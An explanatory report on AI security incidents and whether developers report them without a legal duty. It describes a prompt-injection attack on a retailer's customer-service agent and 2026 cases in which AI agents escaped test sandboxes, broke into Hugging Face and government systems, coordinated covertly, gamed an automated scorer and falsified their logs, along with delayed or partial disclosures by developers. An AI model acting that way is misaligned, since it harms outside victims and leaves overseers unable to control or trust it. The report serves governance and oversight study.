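# Will AI security incidents be reported where the law does not require it?

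## What an AI security incident is and who can be told about it

Incident reporting means describing something that went wrong to people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have relied on it for decades. The best-known American scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Both the practice and its vocabulary are new in AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions influenced the EU's AI Act, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

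Laws now require some reports, chiefly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and from suppliers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts "the vast majority of global AI deployments" outside any reporting framework. It recognises only the EU's mandate and misses those of California, China and South Korea, which Wei and Heim (2026) list in the conference version of their paper. But California's duty, for example, falls on frontier developers, not on a shop or clinic that merely uses AI.

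A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI agent to answer its customers. An agent is software built around a language model that can take actions as well as write text; this one can look up orders and send email. An attacker sends a complaint with a hidden line, in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to email the last hundred customers' records to an outside address. The agent sends them, because language models have no fully dependable way to separate their operator's instructions from text they read on the job. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites two real weaknesses in the data that agents handle, EchoLeak and ShareLeak, the second in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents.

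The retailer might or might not spot the odd email in a log. The customers would find out only if the retailer told them or a criminal used their details. The firm that sold the agent and the developer of the model inside it would see, at most, one more conversation among millions. Many such companies monitor their systems, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the downstream effects of agents could be invisible to them. Data-protection law may require the retailer to report the lost records, but that notice need not reach the other shops that run the same agent with the same weakness.

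### Attacks on AI systems and intrusions by them

The retailer's trouble is an AI security incident in the sense that Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, gave the term. They built their reporting scheme from interviews with practitioners, and the European standards body ETSI later took it as the basis for a standard. Their definition has two conditions, and an event must meet both:

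- The event affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. In plain words, information reaches someone who should not have it, data stop being accurate or complete, or authorised users cannot get at the system.
- The event leads to a harm on a list borrowed from the OECD: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment.

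The leaked records break confidentiality, and if the leak also breaches privacy law it meets the second condition.

In that definition, the AI system is the target. In 2026 a second kind of event became prominent, in which an AI agent is the intruder. Pustozerova and colleagues point to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

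*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, has the most careful vocabulary for such events. It defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The retailer's leak is therefore not a control incident, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. It probably would be one if the agent had emailed the same records to the same address with no attacker involved, as a shortcut to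 closing a complaint.

In a footnote, the agencies distinguish a control incident, which originates in an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, which is done to a system or to information. One event can be both. If an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's server, its operator has a control incident and the company has a cybersecurity incident. Other control incidents, such as an unauthorised payment, involve no security breach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic. A model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department said its systems were never compromised.

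The term "AI security incident" covers both attacks on AI systems and breaches of someone else's security by AI agents. Five months before the guidance, *AI Incident Management*, by NIST staff (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), sketched a similar split between AI as the "object" of an incident and AI as its "subject", though its second category is far wider and includes criminal misuse and plain malfunction. The split causes practical trouble because specialists have long treated protecting an AI system from outsiders as security work and protecting outsiders from the system as safety work. When an agent breaks into a server, its developer therefore sees a safety failure and its victim sees a security failure. Wei and Heim leave attacks on AI systems out of their study, while Pustozerova and colleagues design a report for compromised agents and suggest only that parts of it might also work when the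 agent causes the incident.

### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The retailer had at least two, because its agent obeyed text from strangers and had permission to email any address. Bieringer and colleagues record vulnerabilities separately from incidents because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents, and one incident can depend on several vulnerabilities.

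Vulnerability reporting is much older than incident reporting. Since 1999, a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures has given software flaws standard numbers, and EchoLeak and ShareLeak each have one. A number identifies a flaw but does not show whether an attacker ever used it or who lost what. The public record of flaws can therefore grow even if few incidents are made public. Pustozerova and colleagues find extensive research on attacks but relatively few documented incidents in operation. They attribute this to attackers preferring cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. The same pattern would appear if victims stayed silent, so the count alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

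A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose the retailer's mail filter had blocked the outgoing message. The attack would still have worked on the agent, but no records would have leaked and nobody would have suffered a listed harm. Whether such an event belongs in an incident report depends on whose definition applies. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions and found that the AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, includes near harms, while the OECD's definition and the EU's legal one require actual harm. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for events that need not affect anyone outside the operator, so an agent that escapes its limits and damages nothing has still caused one. Their separate term, "control near miss", covers events that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable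 or imminent risk of one.

If AI resembles medicine, leaving out near misses discards most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. No comparable figure exists for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting the near-miss data needed to calculate one.

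### Who can receive a report

The retailer is what AI law calls a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system. A provider develops the system and places it on the market. The retailer could report the leak to six kinds of recipient.

| Recipient | Who that is in the retailer's case | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Anyone who reads the retailer's statement | Avoid the product, check their own systems, or copy the attack |
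| A regulator or other authority | A data-protection or cybersecurity agency | Investigate, penalise, warn a whole sector |
| The affected party | The hundred customers | Limit their own losses |
| The upstream provider | The agent's vendor and the model's developer | Fix the flaw for every deployer at once |
| A confidential sharing body | An industry group, if the retailer belongs to one | Alert other members without publicity |
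| A research database | The AI Incident Database or a similar archive | Compare cases and look for patterns |

NIST, NSA and CISA treat coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as separate tasks. Their guidance also provides a voluntary channel to the government.

Confidential bodies serve their members. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement, made through the Frontier Model Forum, under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A retailer, for example, is not a party to it. Research databases are open to everyone, but Bieringer and colleagues found that most of them draw on press articles rather than reports by the organisation that built or ran the system,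 so the incidents they list were usually already public.

A report to one recipient does not automatically reach the others. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission survey of consumers who had problems with a product, in which 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If businesses also report mainly to the company they deal with directly, they will complain to their vendor, and the model's developer and the authorities will hear about the problem only if the vendor passes the complaint on.

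Before a report is passed on, someone has to establish where the flaw lies. Bieringer and colleagues want each report to trace the flaw through the supply chain, because a weakness in the model concerns every firm that builds on it, while a careless email permission concerns only the retailer. Records also have to be in forms that other bodies can use. American cybersecurity is a poor precedent, since Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. For AI, even the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users is unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists it as future work, along with information sharing.

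A report can lose all its value if it arrives late, even when it reaches the right party. In another case that Hoefer recounts, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

Reporting could therefore emerge for some recipients and not others. Shops could tell their vendors about every prompt injection without telling the public about any. Developers could warn each other in confidence for years while the research databases kept collecting press reports. A security engineer at one of those developers would think the system worked well, while a shop outside the group would not know it existed.

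### What reports are for

Reports have three main uses. The most urgent is to warn others exposed to the same flaw. Another is to find causes, which matters more with agents than with most software because, as Pustozerova and colleagues observe, an agent assembles its tools and data sources as it runs, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed in testing. For the same reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats reporting as a valuable way to discover harms that no regulator thought to list in advance. The third use, which AI reporting is furthest from achieving, is to measure how often incidents happen. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many, and the question remains unsettled. A single message to the right vendor can be enough for a warning, but measuring frequency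 also requires someone who sees most of the cases.

Governments often also want reports to put pressure on companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) aims, among other things, to give developers an incentive to manage risk better. Wei and Heim warn that this conflicts with learning from reports, because a company that expects a fine for what it admits has a reason to admit less. They found few schemes in other industries that pursue both aims.

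The question is whether organisations that build or run AI systems will regularly report AI security incidents where no law clearly requires it, and to which of the six recipients. Occasional voluntary reports are easy to find, but a regular practice would mean reporting even when the event is dull or embarrassing and no outsider has noticed it. The answer may differ between a frontier developer and a retailer, and between an attack on an AI system and an intrusion by one.

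## What AI developers disclosed in 2026 and what prompted them

During 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each admitted that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems, or interfered with their work, during training or testing. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly required the companies to report this, and no case clearly met the threshold for reporting under state law. The admissions are therefore the best evidence so far of what developers do when they are largely free to stay silent.

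Four dates matter in each case: when the event happened, and when the developer, the affected party and the public each learned of it. Five cases have a usable chronology.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Public found out | Who went public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July (alert), 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim |
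| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | The victim's government |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Around late July, by inference | By 18 September | By 18 September | A newspaper |
| Anthropic's model and US visa forms | May and August | By October | By October | October | The developer |
| Anthropic's model and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October | The developer |

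### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a victim's report, written before the company knew whose agents they were. The company had told law enforcement and was still checking whether the intruders had affected customers' data. It guessed that the model behind the attack was either a commercial one whose safeguards had been defeated or a freely downloadable one without safeguards.

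The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described how slowly it had linked its agents to the break-in. On 17 July, after reading the announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data were safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's research servers, but nobody yet connected this to the break-in. The next day OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

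OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day and the public on 21 July, about a day after finding out. But the attack was already public, law enforcement knew about it, and Hugging Face had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI risked being exposed if it stayed silent.

OpenAI's first account left a good deal out. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the 19 July alert, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the break-in itself. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI also did not mention earlier warnings in the July account. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) listed the questions the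 account left open, including how long detection took and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July OpenAI was promising a technical report but would not say when it would come out.

The August report answered both questions. There had been warnings for two months:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that holds software packages. Around 26 May an internal team saw some of this traffic and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
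- On 27 June an alert led staff to the same server. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had failed under the load, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

On 6 July, within a day of the discovery, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the weakness the agents had used. OpenAI has not named any outsider it told about the agents' takeover of its server before the Hugging Face attack. Its staff described the earlier activity in August at the Black Hat security conference. The takeover alone appears to be a control incident in the terms that NIST, NSA and CISA have since adopted. The public would probably never have heard of it if the agents had gone no further.

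Even the August report had gaps. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's technical account, released four weeks earlier, contained more evidence, including code. OpenAI identified one affected company only as "Organization 1". It explained in a single sentence why its staff had not acted on the message traffic sooner, saying that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not grasped its significance. A separate review of how OpenAI handles such incidents was still under way.

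### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the evidence, which no law required either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

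METR's main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers within hours of setting up the board. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's account implied that test answers need better protection. METR's evidence suggests that the problem was instead impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers estimate at 30–40% of the total, and agents that cheat when they meet one.

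The terms of the investigation limit what it can establish. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The parties also ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. The independent evidence therefore concerns what the agents did. The public relies mostly on OpenAI's account of when it noticed and what its staff did next, though Hugging Face supports that account on some points.

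OpenAI could also redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It also acknowledged a pressure that any investigator who depends on invitations will face in some form. While drafting the report and negotiating redactions, its staff kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, but they stood by their findings.

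The evidence itself had weaknesses. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR's analysis relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents had also tried to falsify their logs. METR found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts and saw no sign of large-scale tampering, but could not rule it out.

### The Medicare statistics portal

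On 28 July OpenAI updated its first account to say that a wider review of its models' activity was finding a small number of cases in which the models had used other people's accounts on outside services, though nothing as severe as the Hugging Face incident. By 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", its security team had recorded a breach of an Australian government system. The chronology comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

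On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the breach. It used an address for security tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency read the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the matter nine days after the email arrived.

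In the email, OpenAI stated that its model had got into the server, listed what the model had read and offered a briefing. But it reported the incident in the form, and through the channel, that security researchers use for vulnerabilities. A team that handles such reports has to check whether each weakness is real, and Services Australia spent the first few days doing that. The news would presumably have reached ministers sooner if OpenAI had phoned to say that its AI had broken into an Australian government system.

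The public heard about the breach from the government. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on 24 September that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the delay. The government had also been managing its own timing, and the tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

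OpenAI then apologised publicly on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. The company named four agencies, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. On 6 October an OpenAI executive answered lawmakers' questions in person, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

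OpenAI's two overlapping cases show that a company can disclose one incident in detail while staying silent about another. When OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, offering its lessons to the whole industry, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. Services Australia did not hear about the breach for another fifteen days.

A smaller case came between the two dates. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites, which anyone can edit, as improvised message boards, and said such incidents called for more transparency. The statement followed journalists' reports that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German site earlier in the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

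### Google's Gemini and three companies

Google's case began with a mistake by Irregular, a contractor that evaluates AI security. In May, Irregular tested Gemini on an exercise built around a fictional company whose name happened to match a real internet domain, and some of the test environments accidentally had internet access. Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, that it did no damage, and that the episode was not a case of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

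Google said all this on 18 September, about four months after the event. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If so, Google knew by around late July. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google's vice-president of security engineering as saying that the company had made sure the three "were made aware". The quoted words don't include when they were told or which companies they were. Irregular also said that the affected parties had been notified, so it is unclear whether they heard from Google or from its contractor.

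Irregular had described the faulty set-up in an earlier report, yet Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, still described Google as having been one of the only AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse. The public could therefore read about the failed test before learning which developer's model was involved.

Google's explanation may well be right, and an agent that mistakes a real target for a practice one is less alarming than hundreds that knowingly leave their assigned task. But the difference mattered little to the three companies, which had been broken into and needed to know which passwords to change.

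### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude had broken into three real companies during tests. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, dates both this announcement and OpenAI's to the summer. Anthropic's probably came second. In July, after OpenAI's admission, Arnold and Llerena called the Hugging Face attack the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public, which they would be unlikely to do if Anthropic had already disclosed its three breaches. Fischer and Presta call Anthropic's report on these breaches comprehensive and cite it as a sign that frontier developers are governing themselves more.

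The visa applications and the false police tip became public in October. Hoefer adds that Anthropic itself reported the visa episode to the government, along with several other unintended actions by its models, and that the State Department had processed none of the 20 applications. Either Anthropic had not noticed the May applications by August, when the model filed more, or it had noticed them and not fixed the cause. In Philadelphia, almost all of the delay the police complained about came before Anthropic detected the false tip, whereas in the Medicare case OpenAI knew of the breach for a month before disclosing it. A reporting deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident would have covered OpenAI's delay but not most of Anthropic's.

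Neither October case involved a break-in, so neither is an AI security incident.

In another case that month, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems, the website eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk. Cathedral had a reason to seek publicity, since a successful break-in advertises a security firm's skill. After the announcement, Anthropic could dispute the details but could no longer choose whether the public would learn of the intrusion.

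### What prompted each disclosure

Developers told victims more readily than they told the public. In all five cases in the table, the affected party eventually heard from the developer, though in Google's case the notice may have come from its contractor. The developer was the first to tell the public in only two cases, the visa applications and the police tip.

In most of the other cases, someone else made the incident public before the AI developer did. Hugging Face announced its own breach, the Australian government announced the Medicare breach, and journalists uncovered the wiki episode and Gemini's intrusions. OpenAI did email Services Australia about the Medicare breach without any known outside prompting, so its private notice was voluntary even though its public statement was not. Services Australia began its checks only after reading the email, and might otherwise never have learned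 of the breach.

Disclosures by rivals may also have prompted developers to disclose. Anthropic's announcement about the three companies seems to have followed OpenAI's, and Google's came after both. The first admission may make the next less embarrassing, or it may lead other developers to search their own logs. The order of the announcements fits both explanations, but OpenAI's case supports the second, since a review that grew out of the Hugging Face incident preceded the discovery of the Medicare breach. If developers are mainly finding incidents they had missed, the 2026 disclosures reflect better searching and are weaker evidence that developers have become more willing to disclose.

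Of the public disclosures on record, Anthropic's in October came closest to being unprompted, since no victim or journalist is known to have forced them. But OpenAI had already apologised to Australia, and Google had already confirmed its own case. As far as the dates show, no developer in 2026 told the public that its own agent had broken into an outsider's system before a victim, a journalist or a rival had raised the subject.

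Developers also disclosed more detail when they were under more pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, which had a vocal victim and worldwide coverage, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages. The state laws require far less, little more than a date and a brief summary according to Arnold and Llerena. Google published only a short statement about its three breaches. Severity explains some of the difference, because a coordinated attack by 700 agents needs more explanation than three mistaken logins.

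### Incidents that stayed secret

The table includes only disclosed incidents, so it does not show what share of incidents developers report. The five disclosures could be most of what happened or a tiny part. An earlier METR report on frontier risks suggests that the total is much larger. It documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Many of these may have harmed nobody outside the companies, but they show how much can happen inside developers without being announced.

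The disclosures also left out some details. OpenAI's July update mentioned a few outside accounts that its models had accessed in other evaluations, but didn't name the services. METR withheld some of the search terms OpenAI had used to find relevant transcripts, because those terms mentioned outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Hugging Face had good enough monitoring to catch the intruders and the skill to reconstruct more than 17,000 of their actions. A small firm might not have noticed them. Parliaments can demand emails from government agencies. The developers involved are among the most closely watched companies in the world, and a break-in by Gemini would make front-page news if a journalist heard of it. An incident involving a lesser-known developer and a victim that never noticed would not have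 become public in any of these ways.

The table can also understate voluntary reporting. A developer that privately warns a victim or a government agency has made a voluntary report, but the report would be missing from the table, as would an incident that the developer concealed. The public record is a poor guide to how often developers give such private warnings.

Every developer disclosure described here concerns an agent that misbehaved during the developer's own training or testing, rather than an outsider attacking an AI product in ordinary use, such as the attack on the online retailer's customer-service agent.

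## Where the legal duty to report stops

How much of the 2026 record was voluntary depends on what the law already required. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own, and older rules on investors and personal data also cover some AI incidents. These are the main duties in Europe and the United States:

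| Duty | Who must report | Trigger | To whom, and how fast | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | National market surveillance authority; 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | EU AI Office; "without undue delay" | Not required |
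| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general; 72 hours | No |
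| US securities rules | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Investors; four business days | Yes |
| US state data-breach laws | Companies that suffer a breach | Exposure of certain personal information | The people affected and sometimes regulators; varies by state | Not automatically |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early-warning system, meant to alert the authorities to harmful patterns in time to act.

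But the Act requires a report only after harm has occurred. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the Act's four kinds of serious incident: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A security breach is not on the list. If an attacker took over a hiring system, looked around and left, the provider would not have to report it under Article 73 unless the intrusion led to one of the four harms.

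According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, the reporting period starts once the provider knows of the incident and has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider then has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other harms, and may send an incomplete report first. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

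For now, the duty has little practical effect. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's Chapter III requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as machinery.

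Chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. If the postponement covers those rules, no system is legally high-risk yet, and Article 73 binds nobody until December 2027. If it covers only the technical requirements, providers must already report serious incidents but do not yet have to keep the logs that would help explain them. Either way, the authorities can expect few reports before the end of 2027.

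### The most powerful models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the EU's AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The article doesn't set a number of days for reporting, according to the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Under the code, developers must collect some of the information in advance, on the grounds that nobody can reconstruct an incident from scratch afterwards.

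The Omnibus delay does not apply to this duty. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

But Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 73, and an agent that breaks into a company and copies files may cause none of the four harms. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidance that includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding, as Fischer and Presta point out.

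### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws share one definition. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
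- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Stealing a frontier model's weights is one of the most serious attacks an outsider could make on a developer. Under this definition, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to injury or catastrophe.

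The laws also limit which developers and models the duty covers. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. Models below that threshold fall outside the duty however capable they are, though California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving them. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

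The deadlines also differ in when they start. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test of reasonable belief. A developer in New York or Illinois therefore cannot delay its report until it finishes a long internal investigation. All three states require developers to report an incident within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

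A report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public cannot read these reports, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. The states will publish anonymised summaries instead, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

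This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether developers obey the law. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the news site Mission Local reported. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

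### Investors, personal data and regulated sectors

No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) covers the older American rules that might apply instead.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company makes that decision itself, and an incident that alarms its engineers may not be large enough to matter to shareholders.

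All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Federal laws add similar duties in sectors such as healthcare and finance. The reporting duty in the EU's data-protection law also depends on personal data. These laws apply whether or not AI is involved, so they cover an attack on an AI agent, as they would a stolen laptop, if the right kind of data was exposed.

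The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. That gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say in public, but it does not require them to report each incident.

### Applying the duties to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force at the time. The governor of Illinois had signed its law on 6 July, five days before the attack began.

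Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against the states' shared definition. They ruled out three of the four categories because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth, deception, applied only if the breach satisfied every part of the definition.

For the duty to apply, the agents had to have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena observed in July that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they did. In August, METR found that some agents had tried to falsify their logs, which makes deception easier to argue. However, METR also concluded that the agents mainly aimed to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether a scorer is part of a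 developer's "controls or monitoring".

The deception also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better. The test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

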